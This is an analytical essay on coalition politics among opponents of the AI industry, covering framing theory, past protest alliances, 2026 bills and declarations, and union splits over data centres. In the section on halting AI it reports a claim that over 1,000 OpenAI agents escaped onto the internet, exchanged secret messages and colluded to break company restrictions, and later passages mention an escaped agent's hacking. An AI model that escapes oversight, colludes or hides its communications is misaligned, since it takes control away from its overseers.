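A frame is an account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. In 1986 David Snow and three colleagues described several ways in which organisers adjust frames to win support. The one that takes the least effort is frame bridging, which links two compatible but unconnected frames. Suppose a parents' group worries about chatbots and a musicians' union worries about copied voices. An organiser could bridge their frames by showing them that the same companies are lobbying against both groups' bills. Neither group would have to change its mind. In the 1980s organisers did this by telephone and direct mail, among other means. The suffragists had to do more, altering their own argument to suit the people they wanted to reach.

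Frame bridging cannot join demands that have little in common. The Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau thought politics could still join them, and he tried to explain how in *On Populist Reason* (2005). Suppose one district asks the government for clean water, another for a school and a third for higher wages. If the government grants the water, the first district is satisfied, but if it refuses all three, they notice that they have the refusal in common and begin to see one opponent behind all their troubles. Eventually one demand, name or slogan stands for the whole list, as Solidarity, the name of a trade union that began in the Gdańsk shipyard, came to stand for nearly everything Poles wanted from their communist government.

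As a coalition takes on more demands, its name has to become less specific, because a precise meaning would exclude some of its members. Laclau called such a name an empty signifier, and he did not intend this as a criticism. He argued that its emptiness lets it unite groups whose demands share no positive content that a more exact slogan could express.

Argentina, Laclau's own country, shows the danger of this. The army overthrew President Juan Perón in 1955, and he spent most of the next 18 years in exile while his supporters campaigned for his return. Left-wing guerrillas expected him to bring socialism, and right-wing union leaders expected him to crush the guerrillas. Both could shout his name at the same rally while he stayed in Spain. On the day he came home, in June 1973, right-wing Peronists opened fire on left-wing Peronists near Ezeiza airport and killed at least 13 people. Laclau's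 explanation is that a president has to make decisions, and with every decision one wing found that Perón had never meant what it had hoped.

A vague slogan lets groups with different aims work together by postponing the bargaining between them. Their disagreements emerge when someone has to turn the slogan into a bill. The delay can be worthwhile if the partners use the time to get to know each other, but not if they discover their differences only when a legislator asks which of two versions of the bill they support.

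An alliance may also put off people outside it. *Coalitions as frames* (2026), a conference paper, describes online experiments in which people read about an environmental organisation. Mentioning that it was in a coalition could change support for it even when the rest of the message stayed the same. When the partner worked on a different polarised issue, the organisation lost some support because readers were less convinced that it was an environmental group. The effect was stronger among Republicans. So a group that opposes AI and wants conservative members has some reason to be careful about which allies it publicly appears with.

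### Coalitions for a day and coalitions for years

Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy distinguished event coalitions from enduring ones in a 2006 article about Seattle. Some 40,000 people protested there in late 1999 against a ministerial meeting of the World Trade Organization, which sets rules for international trade. Unions feared losing jobs to countries with weak labour rights. Environmentalists were angry about a ruling against an American law that protected sea turtles from shrimp nets. The Direct Action Network, a looser body of activists, wanted to shut the meeting down, and its members blocked the streets on the opening day while the unions held a legal rally and march nearby.

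The partners disagreed about trade policy. The main union federation wanted labour standards written into the trade rules, while many of the people in the road wanted no organisation to set such rules at all. They did not have to settle this disagreement during that one week. Each group looked after its own members and tactics, which may have helped turnout. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of 14 protests in which coalitions drew more people when one organisation led the planning and the others concentrated on bringing people along.

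Levi and Murphy argued that members of a lasting alliance have to commit resources, agree on how to make decisions, and have some reason to believe that the others will keep their promises. Steelworkers and environmentalists had already founded a joint organisation before the Seattle protest. Both were fighting Maxxam, a company that controlled an aluminium maker that had locked out its steelworkers and a timber firm that was felling ancient redwoods. In 2006 the Steelworkers' union and the Sierra Club set up another joint organisation, the BlueGreen Alliance, which had staff and a policy programme.

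The Women's March in Washington on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration, responded to an even more obvious threat. Dana Fisher, Dawn Dow and Rashawn Ray asked about 500 people in the crowd what had brought them. Women's rights was the most common answer, but people also named the environment, racial justice, immigration, reproductive rights and other causes, and many gave several. Some answers reflected people's identities; Black marchers, for example, were more likely to mention racial justice. Roughly a third of those surveyed had never protested before.

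These overlapping motives are encouraging for anyone who wants a broad coalition, because they suggest that many marchers already linked the causes in their own minds. But most of the marchers were on the left, and the survey covered only one day, when enthusiasm was high. It could not show whether someone who marched for the climate would later give up an ordinary evening to work on immigration.

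A coalition can also lose what brought it together. Many Democrats who had marched against the Iraq war stopped protesting once their party won the White House in 2008, and their coalition dissolved even though American troops were still fighting. In Wisconsin, a network of unions and environmental groups lasted ten years, largely because the unions supplied its staff and means of communication. When those resources declined, old differences and poor communication ended it. Other coalitions have survived by deliberately building trust. Van Dyke and Amos describe an interfaith coalition that held sessions where ordinary supporters could question anyone who had acted in its name.

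### Three attempts to unite the AI opposition

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Van Dyke associated this sort of threat with coalitions across movements, because it endangered laws that very different people cared about, such as Tennessee's protection for singers' voices and other states' rules on deepfakes. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it, as did 17 Republican governors and, separately, more than 140 organisations. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan on his podcast. The participants used staff, lawyers and audiences they already had, and no single body convened or funded the opposition.

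On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block. The margin overstates the coalition's strength, because most of those senators had not been campaigning against the block. Until the day before, Ted Cruz of Texas, its main advocate in the Senate, had a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened it to five years, with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn dropped the compromise after opponents complained that the exceptions were too weak, and Cruz then voted for removal himself.

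The opponents broke that deal, and to do so they had to agree only on what to delete. Their letters did not commit them to any particular state law, or to a view on whether a good federal law should one day replace the states' efforts. An event coalition like this is easy to revive. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave the same people a reason to contact each other again.

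The Pro-Human AI Declaration was harder to write because it had to say what its supporters were for. It came out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute held in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. Church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and pro-Trump commentators attended. The institute published the declaration in March, and 908 people and 313 organisations have since signed it, including Bannon, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

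The institute has spare resources that most of its partners lack. Much of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Around the time of the Declaration, it began an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The institute presumably also paid for most of the New Orleans meeting.

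*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains 33 principles under five headings. Several are specific demands, such as a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", criminal penalties for executives for catastrophic harm, and a rule that AI systems must never become legal persons. Other principles are vaguer and closer to what Laclau had in mind. A socialist could read the statements that monopolies "must be avoided" and prosperity "should be shared broadly" as a call for public ownership, while a conservative could read them as a call for more competition.

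In the version the institute published, signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles, so signing doesn't oblige anyone to support a bill, give money or oppose a rival proposal. The 33 principles also leave out data centres, electricity bills, copyright, China and preemption. Some of these omissions are probably deliberate, since these are the subjects the signatories would have been most likely to disagree about. But leaving out data centres also means that the principles don't address what the people who fill planning hearings in Indiana are fighting.

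The unions pointed out part of this gap immediately. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, issued a supplement that supported "the spirit" of the Declaration and listed what it thought was missing: stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. This looks like a sensible way to handle disagreement, because the federation could join without pretending that the common text was sufficient.

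Another signatory was Mustafa Suleyman, who has run Microsoft's AI business. Almost nobody can oppose the slogan "pro-human", not even people who build AI for a living, so it is good for collecting signatures but less useful for telling supporters from opponents. The demand for a ban on superintelligence is much more exacting, but Suleyman and the students of PauseAI may find that they interpret it differently if they ever have to apply it to the same system.

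The institute's own polling has a similar limit. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters were asked to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, while 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. But the coalition's partners already agreed on human control and strong oversight, and the poll does not show how voters would settle the questions that divide the partners.

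On 15 September 2026 the institute gathered many of its allies in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The line-up included Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, an evangelical leader, two film actors and politicians from both parties (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios). Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety fears, also spoke. The timing was good because the threat was already being widely reported. The previous weekend, after a series of alarming cyber breaches, several of the industry's own leaders had endorsed slowing down.

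The event required even less of its participants than the Declaration had. Sanders spoke first, then Bannon, and neither had to accept anything the other said. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that they agreed the technology industry had too much power but disagreed about how to deal with China. Whittier's term "collaborative adversaries" fits the two men better than "coalition" does, although feminists and conservatives in the 1980s mostly hid their contacts, while these two shared a stage in front of reporters. Perhaps AI has not yet become a test of loyalty on either side, which would make appearing together less risky for both. Van Dyke and Amos found surprisingly few studies of coalitions on the right, so research offers little guidance here.

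Both the Declaration and the Assembly depended on one wealthy institute to bring the groups together. This can unite strangers quickly, but they might not meet again if the institute stopped inviting them. Wealthy partners can also change what a coalition asks for, even without meaning to. To win the support of Greenpeace and other international organisations, the Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main demand, for rights and autonomy as an indigenous people, and stressed pollution and exploitation. Residents with a complaint about water could face similar pressure to talk about superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Coalition could in time give the partners a structure of their own, if they contribute some of the money and have a real say in decisions.

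Megan Garcia, one of the Assembly's speakers, lost her son to suicide after he talked to a chatbot, and she now campaigns for laws to protect children online. She had already told Curi that parents like her would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in return for "a bad AI law".

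## Where do the aims of the AI opposition conflict?

During 2026, several opponents of the AI companies put their demands into bills and open letters. These documents are specific enough to show where the opponents disagree, whereas people at the Pro-Human Assembly did not have to agree on the wording of a law.

### Halting AI, regulating it or owning it

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

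Supporters of a halt argue that the companies are already losing control of their AI and have not kept their promises to stop. Bernie Sanders's Senate office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay its models if they outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises. Sanders's office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep them.

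Other opponents want the government to approve each powerful model before a company releases it. More than 60 allies of President Trump, including Bannon and Kremer, asked for this in a May letter organised by HumansFirst. The letter, which Curi reported, compares AI with aviation and nuclear systems, which governments inspect closely but allow to operate. Approval would keep the benefits of AI without requiring anyone to trust China to stop as well. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposes even a moratorium, says Congress would "lose the race to China" if it rushed to regulate, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Conservatives who want AI rules have to answer voters who agree with him.

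Whether approval before release is enough depends on when the danger begins. OpenAI's agents broke the rules inside the company, where a check before release might have come too late. But a halt needs a definition of what to halt. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that some models already on sale meet this definition, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any that did. Many people who would ban AI capable of overthrowing the government would not expect the ban to cover software they use at work.

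Michaël Trazzi, an organiser in San Francisco, has tried to get round this problem by asking for less. In September 2025 he and Denys Sheremet spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, asking Google to commit to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop. Four months later a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause that all the other companies joined, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi then led a protest for a conditional pause in March 2026. It drew 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier American AI safety protests. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* credits part of this growth to his leaving out the details of how a pause would work, which would still have to be settled if the companies agreed to one.

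Sanders also wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares in the public interest. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own part of the result. Norway and Alaska already run similar funds with oil money.

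In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to halt AI, because a pause that halved the companies' value would also halve the payment, giving millions of voters a reason to want the pause to end. Sanders answers that the commission could use its votes to slow the companies down. It could, but the commissioners would be choosing between safety and a payment that every household expects.

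Public ownership has attracted some unexpected interest from AI companies and the Trump administration. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public wealth funds, though Sanders does not say that either offered half its shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump has proposed a direct government stake of unspecified size, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likes the idea of a fund. But Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it.

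An earlier bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), tried to serve all these aims. It would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth and give communities a veto over new data centres. The centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs.

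Nearly every group gets something it wants from this list, so it makes a good rallying point, but it would be harder to pass into law. A legislator who wanted only the safety review would have to accept the union labour and the ban on subsidies too, and the moratorium would last until Congress had settled every item. The companies could still train models in the data centres they already have, so the moratorium would not reassure people who think superintelligence is close.

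### Whether to lead with catastrophe or present harms

Opponents of AI also disagree about what to tell the public. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" while AI was already doing harm. Critics who share this view worry about biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. They think speculation about extinction distracts from these problems and suits the technology companies.

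Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a more practical case for leading with present harms. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the warning with their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The paper came out in November, before the larger marches of 2026, but those marches were still small enough that its argument remains relevant.

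The opposite argument starts from the size of the danger. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, suggests that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. Remedies for present harms may also do nothing about the larger one, since a contract that protects actors from digital copies will not stop an AI system from escaping its developers. And campaigners who think extinction is likely would be hiding their real reason for opposing AI if they talked only about water use.

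Local opponents of data centres and AI safety advocates can disagree about water. In September 2025, more than a hundred people spoke against a proposed data centre at the planning commission of Howell Township, Michigan, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. Some AI safety advocates think that complaint is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees. A safety group that shares this view may have to keep quiet about it when it joins such a campaign, because water is its allies' favourite argument.

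The discomfort is mutual. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labour, said that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom think the companies exaggerate what AI can do. The breaches of summer 2026 weakened that belief. They also made present and future harms harder to separate, since a company hacked by an escaped AI agent has already suffered a loss.

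In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the New York Times. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what effects AI could have, how likely those effects were and how much they would matter.

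The catastrophe headlines raised fears of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their readers rated AI's capacity to cause it 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The clearest hint that the headlines distracted people from those harms came in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many comparisons, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

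This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi concluded that the public debate should not be "either-or". But organisations do compete for limited resources. A foundation that gives $1 million to a group working on superintelligence cannot give the same $1 million to one working on biased hiring software, and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings. Hoes and Gilardi measured individuals' attitudes shortly after reading, not grants or legislators' time. None of their groups read both kinds of warning, so the experiments cannot show whether combining them would recruit more people.

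*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 analysis from the research organisation Social Change Lab published by Waging Nonviolence, argued for linking wrongful arrests caused by biased software with insiders' warnings about humanity's future. This approach did not work for everybody at the London march in February 2026. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, thought that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the mood was generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies. He wanted to ally with groups he disagreed with, but did not feel that they were cooperating with him.

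### What Sanders and Bannon want the state to do

Sanders mainly works through Congress, while Bannon looks to the president. SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* draws the same contrast between Bannon and Casar. Casar wants to limit concentrated power by law and fund regulators to enforce the limits, while Bannon wants a president to use concentrated power against the technology industry.

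Legislation has the advantage that the next president cannot cancel it with a signature, but it needs votes. By September 2026, Sanders's data centre bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate, and Ocasio-Cortez's version in the House had 14, all Democrats. A president can act much faster, and Bannon's allies have supported Trump for years, but other people can lobby him too. In May Trump put off signing an order on AI safety, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June only asked companies to let the government review their models for 30 days before release, and expressly did not impose the mandatory approval that the May letter had asked for.

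Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that on 29 September, after a White House summit with technology executives, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI. The order won't make a ban on superintelligence easier to explain, because it gives AI in general nearly the same name.

The two men's methods overlap more than this contrast suggests. Bannon has publicly backed the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez plan to stop new data centres, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. Both also want to restrict exports of AI chips. At the Assembly, Bannon demanded "no chips" for China, while Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, as Curi reported. But Sanders's data centre bill would ban AI chip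 exports to any country without laws comparable to those it demands for the United States, presumably including China. China could end that ban by passing such laws, while Bannon wants to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of the AI industry altogether.

Their wider aims are harder to reconcile. Sanders wants new data centres to use union labour, and the public to own the companies that run on them. Bannon, who calls himself an economic nationalist, also wants to limit the power of global corporations over American workers, but he wants mass deportations, which Sanders opposes. Bannon has set immigration aside because he thinks AI matters more. The issue may return if AI makes jobs scarcer, because who may compete for the remaining jobs will become a more pressing question.

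They also have different reasons to be nervous about the regulator they both want. A progressive might hesitate to let Trump's officials decide which AI models Americans can use, since those officials could favour companies that please the president, while a conservative might worry that a Democrat would one day control a new cabinet agency. Bannon also doesn't speak for the whole right. In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes the internet safer for children, describes a conflict between "free-market extremists" and conservatives who put blue-collar jobs or the family first.

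### Trading state laws for federal safety rules

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years in exchange for new federal duties on the largest developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a company with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how it judged whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to explain how it protected its models from theft, responded to serious incidents and managed models that might evade oversight while still inside the company.

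People who fear losing control of AI have good reasons to consider this trade. The duties would apply in every state, including those without an AI safety law, and would cover a company's internal use of its models as well as their release. State attorneys general could still enforce the safety standards, and states could still regulate how people use AI. The next trade on offer may also be worse. Ted Cruz wants to block state laws while letting companies apply for waivers from federal ones, and he says he is working closely with the White House.

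Even so, prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would make federal standards the most that states could require instead of the least. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that states had done far more for child safety and consumers. Trahan's office had argued in a document accompanying the draft that the federal government should set the safety standards and could implement them better.

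The groups that stood to gain most from the draft would not have borne most of its harm. It would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which artists can use to find out whether a company copied their work. The federal penalties also might not have worried the biggest companies much. A fine of $1 million a day for a whole year would take 73 per cent of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but less than 1 per cent if the company's revenue were $50 billion.

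### Is Anthropic an ally?

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it sells some of the most advanced systems. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network supports candidates from both parties who favour binding rules for AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's political committees, according to Gage.

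Supporters of this arrangement can point to the other side's spending. Two venture capitalists, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network that opposes much AI regulation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Local campaigns cannot raise such sums through small fundraisers such as raffles. Recipients of Anthropic's money also seem to have kept their independence, since Carson, who also leads Public First, fought the preemption that much of the industry wants. A company's staff can also be useful allies, whatever its owners decide. Trazzi aimed his March protest at Anthropic employees who had joined because they expected the company to develop AI responsibly.

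The argument against taking Anthropic's money is that a company will fund advocacy only for rules it can accept. Anthropic could comply with tests and published safety plans, but a ban on superintelligence would threaten its main work. Groups that depended on its money might gradually come to prefer tests to a ban. Sanders's office accuses Anthropic of failing to act on its promise to pause. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that neither was "acting responsibly", according to International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026).

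Left populists want to make all AI-industry money a political liability, which leaves little room for exceptions. But at the Assembly, Sanders asked AI executives to stop funding attacks on candidates who support serious safeguards. Taken literally, that request would permit Anthropic's gift. The alliance has already caused conflict in elections. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, a super PAC that Carson led supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the candidate Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, the Public First network backed Scott Wiener, who wrote a well-known AI safety bill. His rivals included a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez.

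### Five proposals compared

The table below compares the public positions of three factions on five proposals. The AI safety column draws partly on The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, which lists Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among those who signed the May letter. Unions have no column because they disagree among themselves, especially about construction jobs at data centres. Merchant doubted that even the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy.

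| Proposal | Progressive left | Populist right | AI safety groups | Do all three support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence | Yes: Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban | Bannon signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which asks for a ban until there is proof of safety and public support | Yes: ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute | In principle |
| Require federal approval before release | Yes: a condition in Sanders's data centre bill | Yes: the May letter | Yes: Steinhauser and Van Beek signed the May letter | Yes |
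| Stop data centre construction nationwide | Yes: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Split: Bannon is in favour, but Kremer does not support moratoriums | No shared position | No |
| Give the public half of the largest AI companies | Sanders, without co-sponsors in June | No shared position | The Declaration asks only for broadly shared prosperity | No |
| Block state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal safety duties | Sanders voted to remove the ten-year block in 2025 | Bannon opposes blocking state laws | No: Carson and Steinhauser | No |

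All three factions clearly support one of the five proposals, federal approval before release. They also support a second, the ban on superintelligence, as long as the term is left undefined. Even approval means different things to them. The May letter is about AI that could help someone design a bioweapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Sanders's bill would also have the government consider privacy, civil rights and the well-being of working families. A model that posed none of the dangers in the letter but put a million clerks out of work might be approved under the letter's criteria and rejected under the bill's.

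## How do companies win over part of the opposition?

Opponents of AI companies want different things, so a company can sometimes get its way by satisfying only some of them. Co-optation means winning over part of an opposition with a benefit, an appointment or a partial concession.

Suppose a nine-member county council has to vote on a data centre. Two members support it from the start. Two vote with campaigners who want to halt all data centre construction, two with households worried about their electricity bills, and three with construction unions, which will object unless their members get the work. As long as all three groups object, the project loses seven to two.

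The company can't agree to the halt and still build. If it pays to protect household bills, it gains two votes but still loses five to four. If it promises union jobs, it gains three votes and wins five to four, so this is the only concession that works on its own. The households and the campaigners are then a minority, so the company doesn't need to offer either of them anything.

The households could prevent this by agreeing with the unions that neither group will accept the project until the company promises both union jobs and protection for household bills. Together they hold five votes, enough to block the project. If union labour costs the company $20 million, protecting bills costs $30 million and the data centre is worth $100 million to it, the company will pay for both. But the unions could get their jobs without the pact, and by signing it they would put those jobs at risk for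 the households' benefit. They have more reason to sign if the households promise to insist on union labour in later votes, including votes the unions could not win alone.

Including the campaigners is harder. If the pact also required their consent and they withheld it, the unions would get no work. All three groups could agree only if the campaigners accepted less than a permanent halt, perhaps a one-year pause followed by construction with union labour and protection against higher bills.

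### What the building trades gain

Construction unions have a lot to gain from data centres. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and more than $133 billion over two years. Data centres accounted for all of July's growth in non-residential construction. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction was nearly 8 per cent lower in June than a year earlier.

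Data centres accounted for only 2.3 per cent of American construction spending in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but some trades and regions get far more of the work than others. Data centres supply about half the work of Local 26, the electricians' union branch around Washington, D.C., and at least 40 per cent of the hours that building trades members work in central Ohio. In south-western Pennsylvania, a boilermakers' branch that had recruited no apprentices for four years is now assembling a class of more than 200.

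An NPR report carried by KTTZ (2026) describes a fourth-year apprentice in Local 26 who earns $43 an hour and had just gone up to 60 hours a week. With overtime at time and a half or double time, that comes to at least $3,000 a week before tax. He has a seven-year-old daughter and is saving for a home. Construction jobs end when the building is finished, and Todd Vachon, who directs a labour research network at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that union members without new projects live on unemployment benefit until it runs out.

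The companies need the unions too. OpenAI estimated that its plans would require about 20 per cent more skilled tradespeople than exist today, according to GBCA, a contractors' association. On 11 March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU, 2026), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million workers, announced a partnership with OpenAI to expand apprenticeships and support union careers. The partners also agreed to work together on policy and "project entitlement", or getting permission to build. OpenAI put $1.5 million into training and recruitment. The unions gained far more from the construction work than from this money, which added less than 0.1 per cent to the $2.5 billion a year that they and their contractors already spend on training.

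The first project under the partnership was The Barn, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. NABTU promised in *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) that more than 2,500 union tradespeople and apprentices would build it. Protesters were demonstrating against the site by July. Microsoft reached a training agreement with NABTU in April, and Meta announced a national partnership in August.

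The unions give the companies political help in return. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law, "It's helpful to have us in the room." In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data centre construction. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that unions opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, a proposal in Illinois that data centres supply their own energy, and an end to Virginia's sales tax exemption. Katie Muth, a Pennsylvania state senator, said that a weaker, union-backed bill had made it hard to win fellow Democrats' support for her own. In Joliet, Illinois, a resident complained that union members with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs" had bullied people as they entered a council meeting.

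### A divided labour movement

Many of the building trades' fellow unions see AI as a threat to their members. The AFL-CIO has to represent both sides, since its 65 unions include electricians, nurses, teachers and flight attendants. In April its president, Liz Shuler, joined Sanders and other union leaders at a press conference and called a race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Sanders wanted a moratorium on data centres, but of the union leaders there, only those of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown. Of those two unions, only National Nurses United formally endorsed Sanders's bill.

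The federation settled its position at its June convention, where the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) accused "Big Tech billionaires" of pushing flawed and dangerous technology into every part of the economy. The resolution demands that employers bargain with workers over AI and that the law protect people from surveillance, discrimination and job loss. It asks for union labour on data centres, from manufacturing the parts to running the buildings. It also says data centres should pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and that any tax breaks should come with labour standards and be recoverable if a company breaks the terms, but it doesn't ask for a moratorium.

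Shuler has called the choice between jobs and communities a false one. The resolution partly supports her, because a data centre can use union labour and also pay for its own power. But union construction jobs do little for a nurse who fears that AI will replace her judgement. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution did too little about AI and wanted every union in one room to discuss how AI was affecting their sectors.

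AFSCME, a large public-sector union, has gone further than the federation. Its August convention resolution, *Data Centers* (2026), opposes subsidies and would prohibit non-disclosure agreements as far as the law allows. The union tells its branches to consider supporting state and local moratoriums. It also asks for local hiring, apprenticeships and the usual wages for the trade, so construction workers would gain from these terms wherever a project went ahead.

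The American Federation of Teachers runs a national academy that trains schoolteachers to use AI, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, stood beside Sanders in April and insisted that human beings, not chatbots, must be in charge of society. But in May she said that her union did not support the moratorium and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO". The union's affiliate for university professors had endorsed the moratorium.

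The academy gives the teachers' federation something to lose if it quarrels with the companies. But Weingarten's explanation is plausible even if the academy had no influence on her, because a teachers' union has its own reasons not to fight the electricians over their jobs. Company money also hasn't stopped her from criticising the industry in public. Stronger evidence of company influence would be a demand that the union dropped after the academy opened, with no other obvious reason.

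The argument between the unions reached the newspapers in August, when Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, wrote in the New York Times that people should support data centres if they wanted to keep using services such as Instagram, online banking and AI chatbots. Tyler Turner, who leads the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian in September that unions must unite against building data centres because of the technology the centres make possible.

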